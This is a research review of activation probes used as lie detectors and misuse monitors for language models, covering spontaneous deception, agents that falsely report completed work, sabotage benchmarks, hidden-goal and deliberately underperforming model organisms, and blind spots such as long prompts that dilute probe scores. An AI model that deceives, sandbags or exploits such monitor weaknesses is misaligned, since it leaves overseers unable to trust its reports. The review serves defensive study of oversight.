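*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found a severe blind spot for spontaneous lies, the kind that matter most in deployment. The study used a linear probe to flag deceptive responses during training so that a more careful reviewer could check them. Each scenario gave a model some embarrassing facts and a question from someone who would want to know them. The researchers collected a truthful and a deceptive response to each scenario. They usually had to instruct the model to deceive, but sometimes it did so unprompted.

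Overall, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers also measured, separately for each kind of lie, how often the probe scored a deceptive response above the truthful response to the same scenario. This rate was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.61 and 0.72 with probes trained on each model's own responses, and 0.54 and 0.53 with probes trained on text from other models. At the working threshold, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

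This did not show in the high overall figures because spontaneous lies were rare in the test set (122 of 2,928 for the larger model). A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed at random on the spontaneous ones would still have an AUROC of 0.98 on this set.

The researchers caution against concluding that the probe is broken, because many of the lies it missed are subtle and mislead by omission, euphemism or selective emphasis. In one case, explosives had passed through a shipping company's checks disguised as religious artefacts, and the responses labelled "truthful" and "deceptive" both told the customer this in nearly the same words. The probe gave them almost identical scores, which seems reasonable. If many labels are like this one, even a perfect detector would score well below 1. Missing subtle lies is still a practical problem, though, because a capable deceiver's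 lies would presumably also be subtle.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A linear probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two settings were related but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (unrelated directions would have about 0.01), so a probe that follows the instructed direction picks up only part of the spontaneous signal.

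The signal that Luikham's probe detected arose as the model answered. A probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of only 0.604, which is evidence against the idea that Luikham's probe had learned to recognise scenarios that invite deception. It may still have been detecting a mismatch between the answer and the facts in the prompt, which is a contextual cue. Probes trained to make finer distinctions, sorting instructed responses into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

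The two studies used different scenarios and judges, and Luikham's prompts deliberately gave the model an incentive to deceive, which may have produced more blatant lies. Together, the studies suggest that how well probes detect a lie depends more on how clear the lie is than on whether the model was instructed to tell it.

In Nyoma (2026), *Rift*, a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on science and history. Every lie used the same roleplay template, so this perfect transfer between topics is weaker evidence of generalization to other kinds of deception than it looks.

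### A high AUROC with low recall

AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, give false reports of their own work without being told to. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 477 everyday tasks that put some pressure on the agent, such as a corrupted file or a notice from a supposed authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted them all. These are contextual falsehoods because a second model compared each report with the record of the agent's actions.

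The researchers ran transcripts from Gemini agents through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall was 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. The AUROC alone does not reveal the low recall at the strictest threshold. There were only 37 deceptive transcripts, and the probe caught seven of them at the 1% rate, so the true recall there could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

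Zhang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate per turn, which understates the share of honest tasks flagged at least once. Agents in the benchmark averaged 16 turns per task, so a 1% rate would flag about 15% of honest tasks if false alarms on different turns were independent. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which would lower that figure.

The probe scored 0.979 on reports written by Gemini, using activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the text. Those activations do not record what Gemini represented internally when it wrote the reports. A probe can therefore score highly on contextual falsehoods without detecting any trace of deceptive intent, and a high score cannot show that it would detect an introspective lie.

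### FIBS: more varied training data

One way to keep probes from learning incidental features of their training lies is to vary the lies until no incidental feature works for all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". In this example, the reply is false if it is "No" after an honest answer or "Yes" after a dishonest one.

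This design rules out two shortcuts. The probe cannot rely on the word "Yes", which is true as often as it is false, or on the original lie, because a confession after a lie is honest. The label depends on the combination of the two, like the danger from the two valves in the earlier example. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed whether the final reply is false and stored the result in a form the probe can read.

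Another 18% of the transcripts contain responses that models generated in deception games, under pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant behaved badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues included text from other models in the same families so that authorship would not reveal the label. They used equal numbers of lies and honest replies, controlled for length and number of messages, and limited each family to 8,000 transcripts. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the falsehoods are contextual or concern well-known facts, so the labels apply to any competent model.

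They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers:

- The **linear ensemble** has a separate linear probe for each layer, reads the last token and averages the scores.
- The **MLP ensemble** works in the same way but uses small nonlinear networks.
- The **EFC probe** joins the activations from all six layers at each token t and compresses them into a short list uₜ. It then scores the text from the average ū of these lists and from their covariance, C = average of (uₜ − ū)(uₜ − ū)ᵀ, which records the properties that rise and fall together across the text.
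- The **axial probe** is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers, with no assumption about where the signal lies.

To score a response, the researchers add a question and compute the probe's output for both possible replies. The contrast score is

contrast = s("No") − s("Yes")

if "No" is the reply that would be a lie. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an alarming topic, cancels out.

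### Results on sabotage by agents

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After every step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a similar benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

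The advantage was larger at a low false-positive rate. With 1% of harmless steps flagged, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the start of sabotage than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model. Performance kept rising as the researchers added data, up to the full dataset, and probes on larger models did better than probes on the smallest ones. Probe design mattered less, with the four kinds within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble reached 0.89.

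Several features of this test favour the probes. The agents sabotaged because their instructions told them to, so the test provides little evidence about spontaneous sabotage. The text monitors did not see those instructions, whereas the agent's activations probably reflected them. Detecting the instructions could have helped the probes, but would not have been enough, because steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, and they chose a more specific question for BashArena because vaguer ones raised too many false alarms. The strongest commercial monitors blocked many of the requests, so the probes could not be compared fairly with them.

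### Results on hidden goals

FIBS is more relevant here because of its results on introspective falsehoods, which were almost absent from its training data. The researchers used seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues, all based on Qwen3.6-27B, and trained an eighth. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, which it sometimes did, and collected its denials. They removed the written reasoning, so that nothing in the text distinguished the lies from the honest denials.

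The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. On the two organisms with a secret about the user's gender, it scored 0.81 and 0.83. Although it was never trained on a hidden goal, it did much better than the probes in the earlier study, whose median AUROC was 0.75. The studies selected test cases differently, so the gain may not come entirely from the new data.

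The probe might have been reacting to the topic of each hidden goal, which had appeared many times in the organism's fine-tuning data, much as probes on filtered models detected unfamiliar medical text. The eighth organism makes it possible to check this. It steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its prompt describes them as enterprise customers, and behaves like the original model when the prompt describes them as free users. It denies the goal to both. For enterprise customers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and flagged 94% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. For free users, it flagged only 2%. The question and the organism were the same in both cases, so topic cannot explain the difference. But the AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so familiarity or some trace of the goal may have contributed a little.

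Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism in effect adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona does not "believe" it has the goal. The same idea may account for the clearest failure, which was on an organism that deliberately does badly at maths, where the AUROC was 0.63. Cooney and colleagues had found that organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, so the goal certainly affects their behaviour, but it may not be active when someone only asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation.

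A simple self-report baseline did as well as the probes on this test. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The model's output probabilities therefore contained the information without any trained detector, which is further evidence that the feature exists but also suggests that finding it may not require a probe. On agent sabotage, the best probes did better than self-report at the 1% false-positive rate.

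The organisms' lies may also be easier to detect than lies that emerge from ordinary training. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that had been visible in the written reasoning before they removed it, and each organism learned its goal from examples that stated the goal explicitly.

### Is the information there?

Yoo and Skapars (2026) made the most direct attempt to locate the fault in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a linear probe on roleplayed deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on three other datasets. In two, a simulated trader conceals or denies insider trading, and in the third, the model deliberately underperforms.

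They described the activations by their principal components, the independent directions along which the roleplay data vary most. If the columns of V are the first 100 of these directions and μ is the average, each text becomes a list of 100 numbers,

z = Vᵀ(h − μ)

and a probe may use all of them or only a chosen few.

| Probe | Trading report | Trading denial | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
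| Trained on roleplay, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The 100 components come from the roleplay data alone, but a linear probe can use them to separate lies from honest answers in all three targets, so the feature is present in the representation.

Yoo and Skapars then tested whether roleplay data could ever produce a good probe. They used part of each target dataset to find the most helpful components, but set the probe's weights using only roleplay examples. With between 8 and 15 components on average, this probe performed nearly as well as the one trained on the target. The roleplay data therefore contained a signal that transferred. The ordinary probe did not isolate it because it gave weight to other components that worked just as well on roleplay but failed elsewhere.

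The search needed labelled examples of the target, which a developer may not have. As a substitute, the researchers had a language model describe each component from the texts that activated it most and least, and rate how general the contrast seemed. Restricting a probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC on the trading report from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised it on underperformance only from 0.606 to 0.662. These results come from one layer of one small model and one source of training lies.

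### Two readings of the failures

One possible explanation is that models represent deception well enough, but probes trained on narrow examples learn the wrong cue. The evidence for this is strong when the lies are instructed or contextual. Probes trained on the target lies nearly always detect them from the same activations. Yoo and Skapars recovered most of the lost performance by leaving out components, and FIBS improved transfer by varying the examples. Both results would be expected if the probes were mistrained.

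The main objection is that a probe trained on the target data shows only that two groups of texts differ. In a dataset of insider trading, lies may be shorter or more formal than confessions, and a probe could learn that difference. Zhang and colleagues' result strengthens this objection, because their probe did well on activations from a model that was not deceiving anybody. Even a near-perfect score on held-out texts from the same dataset does not prove that the model has a feature for its own deception.

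The other reading is that some natural forms of deception have no stable representation. A model that gives a false answer by reflex may hold no belief that the answer contradicts. A model that leaves out an awkward fact may be doing the same thing internally as when it summarises. The near-chance scores on spontaneous lies fit this account, and so does the maths organism, whose secret became readable only when the conversation brought it up. Both results also have less drastic explanations. Some of the spontaneous lies hardly count as lies, and a secret that becomes readable later is still represented somewhere while it is inactive.

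Current evidence better supports the first reading for blatant lies, including most denials of hidden goals. Existing tests cannot settle the question for subtle spontaneous deception because they vary the clarity of the lie, the quality of the label and the training of the probe together.

An oracle test on better examples could settle the question. Researchers would need several hundred spontaneous deceptions from many unrelated scenarios, with separate evidence for each that the model was using the hidden fact at the time. The French translations are a good example of such evidence, because the model's choice of word endings reveals a belief that it denies. Each deception would also need an honest counterpart with the same wording, from a case where the statement was true or the model did not know it was false, so that a probe could not rely on style. The researchers would then train linear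 and nonlinear probes at several layers on some of the scenarios and test them on the others.

If those probes succeeded where existing ones fail, the information would be present in the activations, and the existing probes would be failing because of their training examples. If they stayed near chance even with plenty of examples, while the model's behaviour still depended on the hidden fact, the activations would contain no readable sign that the model's statement contradicted that fact. No choice of training lies could then make a probe on those activations work.

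## Experiments in repairing a weak detector

Trying to repair a weak detector can show whether its labels or its features were at fault. Most of the researchers in this section wanted to improve detectors rather than diagnose them, but their results are useful for both.

### A handful of real examples

A developer with only a few examples of a hazard could train a probe on all the available harmless examples or only an equal number. To compare these options, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam emails, with 1,750 ordinary emails as the harmless class. They also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise dishonest answers to MASK questions, with 340 harmless examples. They weighted the two classes equally in training so that the larger one would not dominate.

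The table shows how much adding the extra harmless examples improved results compared with a balanced training set, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. The last two rows are for the email probes applied to text messages.

| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
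| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A likely explanation is that harmless examples keep the probe from relying on irrelevant differences. A probe trained on only one spam email and one ordinary email could separate them by topic or length instead of by whether they are spam. Seventeen hundred ordinary emails show how much topic and length vary among harmless emails, but not how text messages vary, which would explain why the gain did not carry over to text messages.

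The weighting may matter less than the extra examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted linear probes on heavily imbalanced data, and weighting changed AUROC by −0.021 to +0.004.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples to detect spam. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and some smaller models did better than larger ones on text messages.

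These results cannot show whether a few labels would help when a feature is missing, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases that the model already handled correctly. They dropped every email that the model misclassified when asked directly, and every MASK question that it answered wrongly when not pressured to lie. Filtering the emails this way nearly guarantees that the model has a feature for spam, but filtering the MASK questions guarantees only that the model can answer them correctly, not that it has a feature for honesty.

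### Synthetic examples

When real examples of a hazard are scarce, a developer can ask a language model to write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real emails did. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have begun learning GPT-4o mini's style.

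Fully synthetic training sets can work well for some properties. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes interactions entirely on text from GPT-4o, and the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets. Adding 32 real examples improved the probes, as one would expect of a mistrained detector. The synthetic text still helped when the researchers had 256 real examples. However, the probes also learned some incidental features. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

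Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how far synthetic data falls short of real data. Checkervarty trained probes of the same form on Gemma 3 27B to detect three properties. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a general prompt that defined the property or a detailed one that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The table gives average AUROCs for probes trained on 590 synthetic examples. The last column is instead for probes trained on part of each real test set and tested on the rest.

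| Property | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Reply is harmful | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The activations and the form of the probe are the same in every column, so the gaps come from the training data. For the instruction property, training took far fewer real examples than synthetic ones. A probe trained on 170 real examples, from sources matching the test sets, had an AUROC of 0.932. Reaching the same AUROC took 590 synthetic conversations from the best of the four language models.

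Instruction probes need more data because a reply can fail to follow an instruction in several unrelated ways. It might refuse a harmless request, contradict a document the user supplied, or answer an earlier question again. With real data, probes trained on one kind of failure detected the others poorly, with a median AUROC of 0.59. The corresponding median for probes of high-stakes situations was 0.87.

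Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a training set. For a single kind of conversation, a probe makes half of its eventual improvement within about 7 to 17 examples, whichever property it detects. For a mixture of K kinds, this number grows by a factor of roughly

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

where T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the rest. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and so is R. If they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For the six kinds of instruction failure, the rule gives 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7. With real data it was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets. This fits the success of the varied FIBS dataset, and it suggests that thousands more examples of one kind of lie would add little.

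### Staged behaviour

A developer who wants to detect a model's own misconduct can also stage examples by writing it into the model's responses and recording the activations. These examples can make the probe worse if it uses activations from the wrong part of them.

*testing few shot coup probes*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, trained probes on real and staged examples of bad behavior. The experimenter instructed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answer with a hostile phrase whenever a question contained a trigger. The real examples were the model's answers to questions with the trigger. The staged ones were normal answers to questions without the trigger, with the phrase added by hand. A probe that read only the first five tokens of each answer did better when trained on five real bad examples and five harmless ones than when trained on five real, 308 staged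 and 313 harmless ones.

This is probably because a language model computes each token's activations only from the text up to that point. The start of a staged answer therefore has the activations of a harmless answer, whatever phrase comes later, and the probe was in effect learning from 308 wrong labels. When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, staged examples alone were enough for a perfect AUROC, but it then only had to recognise the phrase. More surprisingly, staged examples were also enough at the final layer of a larger Qwen model whose trigger made it answer incorrectly, with no fixed phrase to recognise.

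*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) also reports that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning worked on reasoning the model generated itself. The method compresses the activations into 128 numbers meant to track the overall course of the reasoning and drop details of individual tokens. Those details may be where synthetic text differs most from natural text.

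However, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied lie detectors in preference learning and found that false positives could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training data did not match the responses it later screened. Staged examples seem to work when they share the signal that the probe will detect in use, but a developer without real examples cannot check this directly.

### Joining the features of several networks

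If one network lacks a feature, another may have learned it. Yang, Zhang and Bottou propose training several networks separately and joining their activations into one long list,

z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄)

on which the developer trains a single linear probe. Their argument about redundant features predicts that this will help. In the factory example, one network might encode the spot and another the streak, depending on their random starting points, and the joined list would contain both.

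In a 2023 experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained four copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same ImageNet photographs from different starting points. The table compares linear probes on the four networks' joined features with probes on single networks. iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs, and CIFAR-100 contains small images of 100 kinds of object.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
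|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 93.9 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four joined ResNet-50s | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

Joining the four networks raised accuracy on iNaturalist by about 9 percentage points over a single network of the same size, but by less than 1 point on ImageNet. The networks had evidently learned different features that were nearly interchangeable for the pretraining task but not for the new one. A larger single network did no better on the new tasks.

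Yang, Zhang and Bottou then tested whether the gain requires more training. They compared one ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps with four trained for 100,000 steps each. Accuracy on iNaturalist was 33.7% with the single network, 42.9% with the four together, and 46.2% with five networks trained for 80,000 steps each. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The four networks took slightly less computation to pretrain than the single one, but they take four times as much to run and give the probe four times as many activations.

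These experiments show that a single network's features were inadequate for a linear probe. They do not show whether the lost features were missing or entangled, because nobody reports trying a nonlinear probe on one network. The repair also has limits for monitors. Four networks trained on the same data will all lack a feature for a hazard absent from that data. If the monitor is meant to detect what a chatbot is concealing, another network's activations can help only to the extent that the chatbot's text reveals it.

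### Encoders built for one subject

Another repair is to pretrain a new network on text about the hazard. Rathi and Radford did this for medicine, because their filtering experiments needed a classifier that could mark medical tokens and took little compute to run. To get labels, they selected 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and marked the tokens that activated them. They then used these labels to train linear probes on several frozen models. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

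| Frozen model | Parameters | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New model that fills in hidden words | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Pair of models reading in opposite directions | 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half its text from medical papers | 61 million each | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
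| Largest pair | 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The new models trained on educational web pages, and those in the last three rows also trained on the medical papers. Rathi and Radford conclude that small models built for a task can beat larger general ones. The results support this, since even the 65-million-parameter model outperformed a model six times its size.

However, the extra medical text had almost no effect, raising the validation score by 0.004 and lowering the test score by 0.003. Using separate models to read in each direction helped much more, but it also doubled the number of parameters. If the 224 million parameters are for each direction, as the 61 million were, the largest pair is slightly bigger than ModernBERT. The best evidence that specialised data helps is the gain from the first new model. The researchers suspected that this gain came from the educational pages, but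 the model also differed from ModernBERT in other ways.

All the probes were linear and used the same labels, so the better scores came from better features. ModernBERT's features still carried some medical information, since its probe scored 0.794. The labels themselves came from the activations of a general model, Gemma 2 9B, which must have represented medical content fairly well. A specialised encoder provided similar information with much less compute.

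### A procedure for finding the failure

These repairs suggest a procedure for a developer whose detector is missing hazards. The developer collects labelled hazards and harmless cases from the same field, and keeps some back for testing. After using the test cases to rule out a threshold miss, the developer trains four new detectors on the remaining examples:

1. a linear probe of the same form as the existing detector, on the same activations;
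2. a more flexible probe, and probes on other layers;
3. a fine-tuned copy of the whole model;
4. a probe on a specialised model, pretrained on data from the relevant field.

All four must face the same test cases. The simplest detector that succeeds indicates the failure.

| Simplest success | Likely failure | Repair | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Mistrained detector | Use better training examples | Instruction following in Gemma 3 27B |
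| Flexible probe or other layer | Entangled feature | Keep the new probe | Sabotage by Kimi K3 agents |
| Fine-tuned model | Feature missing or badly entangled | Fine-tune, or add a separate detector | X-rays of metal castings |
| Specialised model | Feature missing, or too entangled for the available labels | Change the model | Cancer in tissue slides |
| None | Unclear | Check the labels and the raw input | Subtle spontaneous lies |

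If the fine-tuned model succeeds, fine-tuning may have amplified a faint feature or created a new one. Either way, probes on the frozen activations will not be enough.

The test cases should come from scenarios that are absent from the training set, because a probe that only recognises dangerous-looking situations could pass a test that reuses the training scenarios. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), probes on a Llama model identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801. That probe's accuracy was only 5.1 points better than always guessing the more common behaviour. This check matters most for flexible probes, because they can memorise their training examples.

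Checkervarty's instruction probes illustrate the procedure. A developer who trained a probe on 590 conversations from the general prompt would get an AUROC of about 0.71. The next step is to retrain the same kind of probe on real examples, which raises the AUROC to 0.98. The developer can stop there and conclude that the detector was mistrained. Switching to a nonlinear probe or a new model would waste money. A more detailed prompt would raise the AUROC to about 0.84, and 300 real examples would raise it to 0.97.

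Suppose instead that the developer is monitoring Llama 3.2 1B. Checkervarty found that instruction probes on this model barely improved with more synthetic data. The study reports no probe trained on real examples for this model, so the result doesn't establish that such a small model lacks a feature for following instructions. The synthetic data could be at fault, as they were for Gemma. The developer would have to train a linear probe on real examples first, and try the other three detectors only if it failed.

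McKenzie and colleagues ran part of the procedure on probes that detect high-stakes conversations. Their best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best language model reading the text caught 55%. Since the language model also missed nearly half with access to the full text, the probe's features probably explain only part of its poor recall.

### When there are no examples of the hazard

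The procedure needs examples of the hazard, which developers of monitors for rare hazards tend to lack. A few are not enough, because if a detector catches 18 of 20 test hazards, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, a range too wide to separate most of the rows in the table. Testing also requires many harmless cases, since with only 100 of them, a 1% false-positive rate depends on a single case.

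The closest way to test a detector on a hazard nobody has seen is to leave out each known kind in turn, train on the others, and measure how well the detector finds the omitted kind. Checkervarty ran this test with real examples. For high-stakes situations, training on the other kinds gave 95% of the AUROC improvement from training on all of them. For instruction following, it gave only 51%. The Gemma probes that reached 0.98 could therefore still miss a new way of disregarding instructions, even though the known ways are easy to read from the activations. The test covers only kinds of hazard that someone has thought to include, and a new one may resemble none of them.

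Even plentiful examples may not be enough if a hazard follows no pattern a detector can learn. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose bad behaviour depends on a trigger that works like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to any efficient test. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a probe could fit every training example and still do no better than guessing on new inputs. In that case all four detectors could fail, and the developer could not tell from the results whether the cause was such a trigger or bad labels.

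## Evidence from monitors in use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run monitors that read activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe screens inputs before a classifier that needs more computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

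Real traffic is more varied than any benchmark, so it could expose blind spots that researchers have missed. But developers mostly learn about the cases their monitors flag, so they are less likely to learn about the missed cases that make up a blind spot.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such a system in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini. Because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, the researchers also tested the probes on harmless security requests, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

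The probes' worst failures involved long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. To make long attacks, they placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. They made harmless long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in a similar way from ordinary coding questions. They also tested attacks in which a conversation becomes malicious over several turns.

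| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

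Averaging fails because it dilutes the attack. Suppose each token of an attack scores 3 and each harmless token scores −1. If the attack takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.996, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. An attention probe can give more weight to suspicious tokens, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still add up to more.

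The MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which scores every token differently. It adds up each head's highest score, so harmless text cannot dilute an attack's score. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold, and tokens were independent, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

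The selected probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens,

v̄ₜ = (Σ αⱼvⱼ) / (Σ αⱼ), summed over the ten tokens that end at t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight, and then takes the highest of these averages. A single stray token is less likely to raise an alarm, and an attack only has to dominate one short window. An automated search that generated about 2,500 probe designs also arrived at designs similar to MultiMax.

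Training on long prompts also worked, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones as well, so the activations contained a readable signal and the original fault was in the probe's training. The original probe's threshold may have contributed to the misses, since the researchers had set it using short prompts.

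It is less clear why the selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when it read the text. The probe's training data included synthetic examples of such attacks, and on short attacks both missed 8.6%. Training a probe on many more real multi-turn attacks would help show whether the misses came from the features or the training examples.

### Why pair a probe with a language model?

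The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about one flag in 78 would be correct. To account for this problem, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

They then built a cascade like the one McKenzie and colleagues proposed, in which a language model reads only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It worked best when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. But the uncertainty is large, and most of the error estimates overlap.

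This design corrects the probe's mistakes only when its score is uncertain. If the activations lack a feature for some rare attack, the probe may give the attack a very low score, as it would an ordinary coding question. The system would then clear the attack without sending it to the language model, even if the language model could have detected it from the text. To look for such cases, a developer can also send the language model a random sample of the prompts that the probe scored very low.

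### A cyber-misuse probe with a million labels

Reflection built a probe for its Beam model that scores every token of a conversation while keeping a running summary of what came before. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a language model labelled the training data. It first split each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and then worked through a fixed set of questions about Reflection's cyber policy. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches, and it labelled the passage only if every branch led to the same verdict. Reflection trained the probe on about a million labelled passages.

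Reflection set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On the test set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3 reading the text detected 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The difference in detection was much smaller for whole conversations, where the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. When the threshold was tightened to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the difference grew, with the probe detecting 80.2% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 64.9%.

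The same judge labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn the judge's labelling patterns from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Some of the probe's advantage may come from reproducing those patterns rather than from detecting harm better.

Results also varied with the source of the conversations. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside suppliers of test data.

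| Source | Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | Caught, 5% setting | Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

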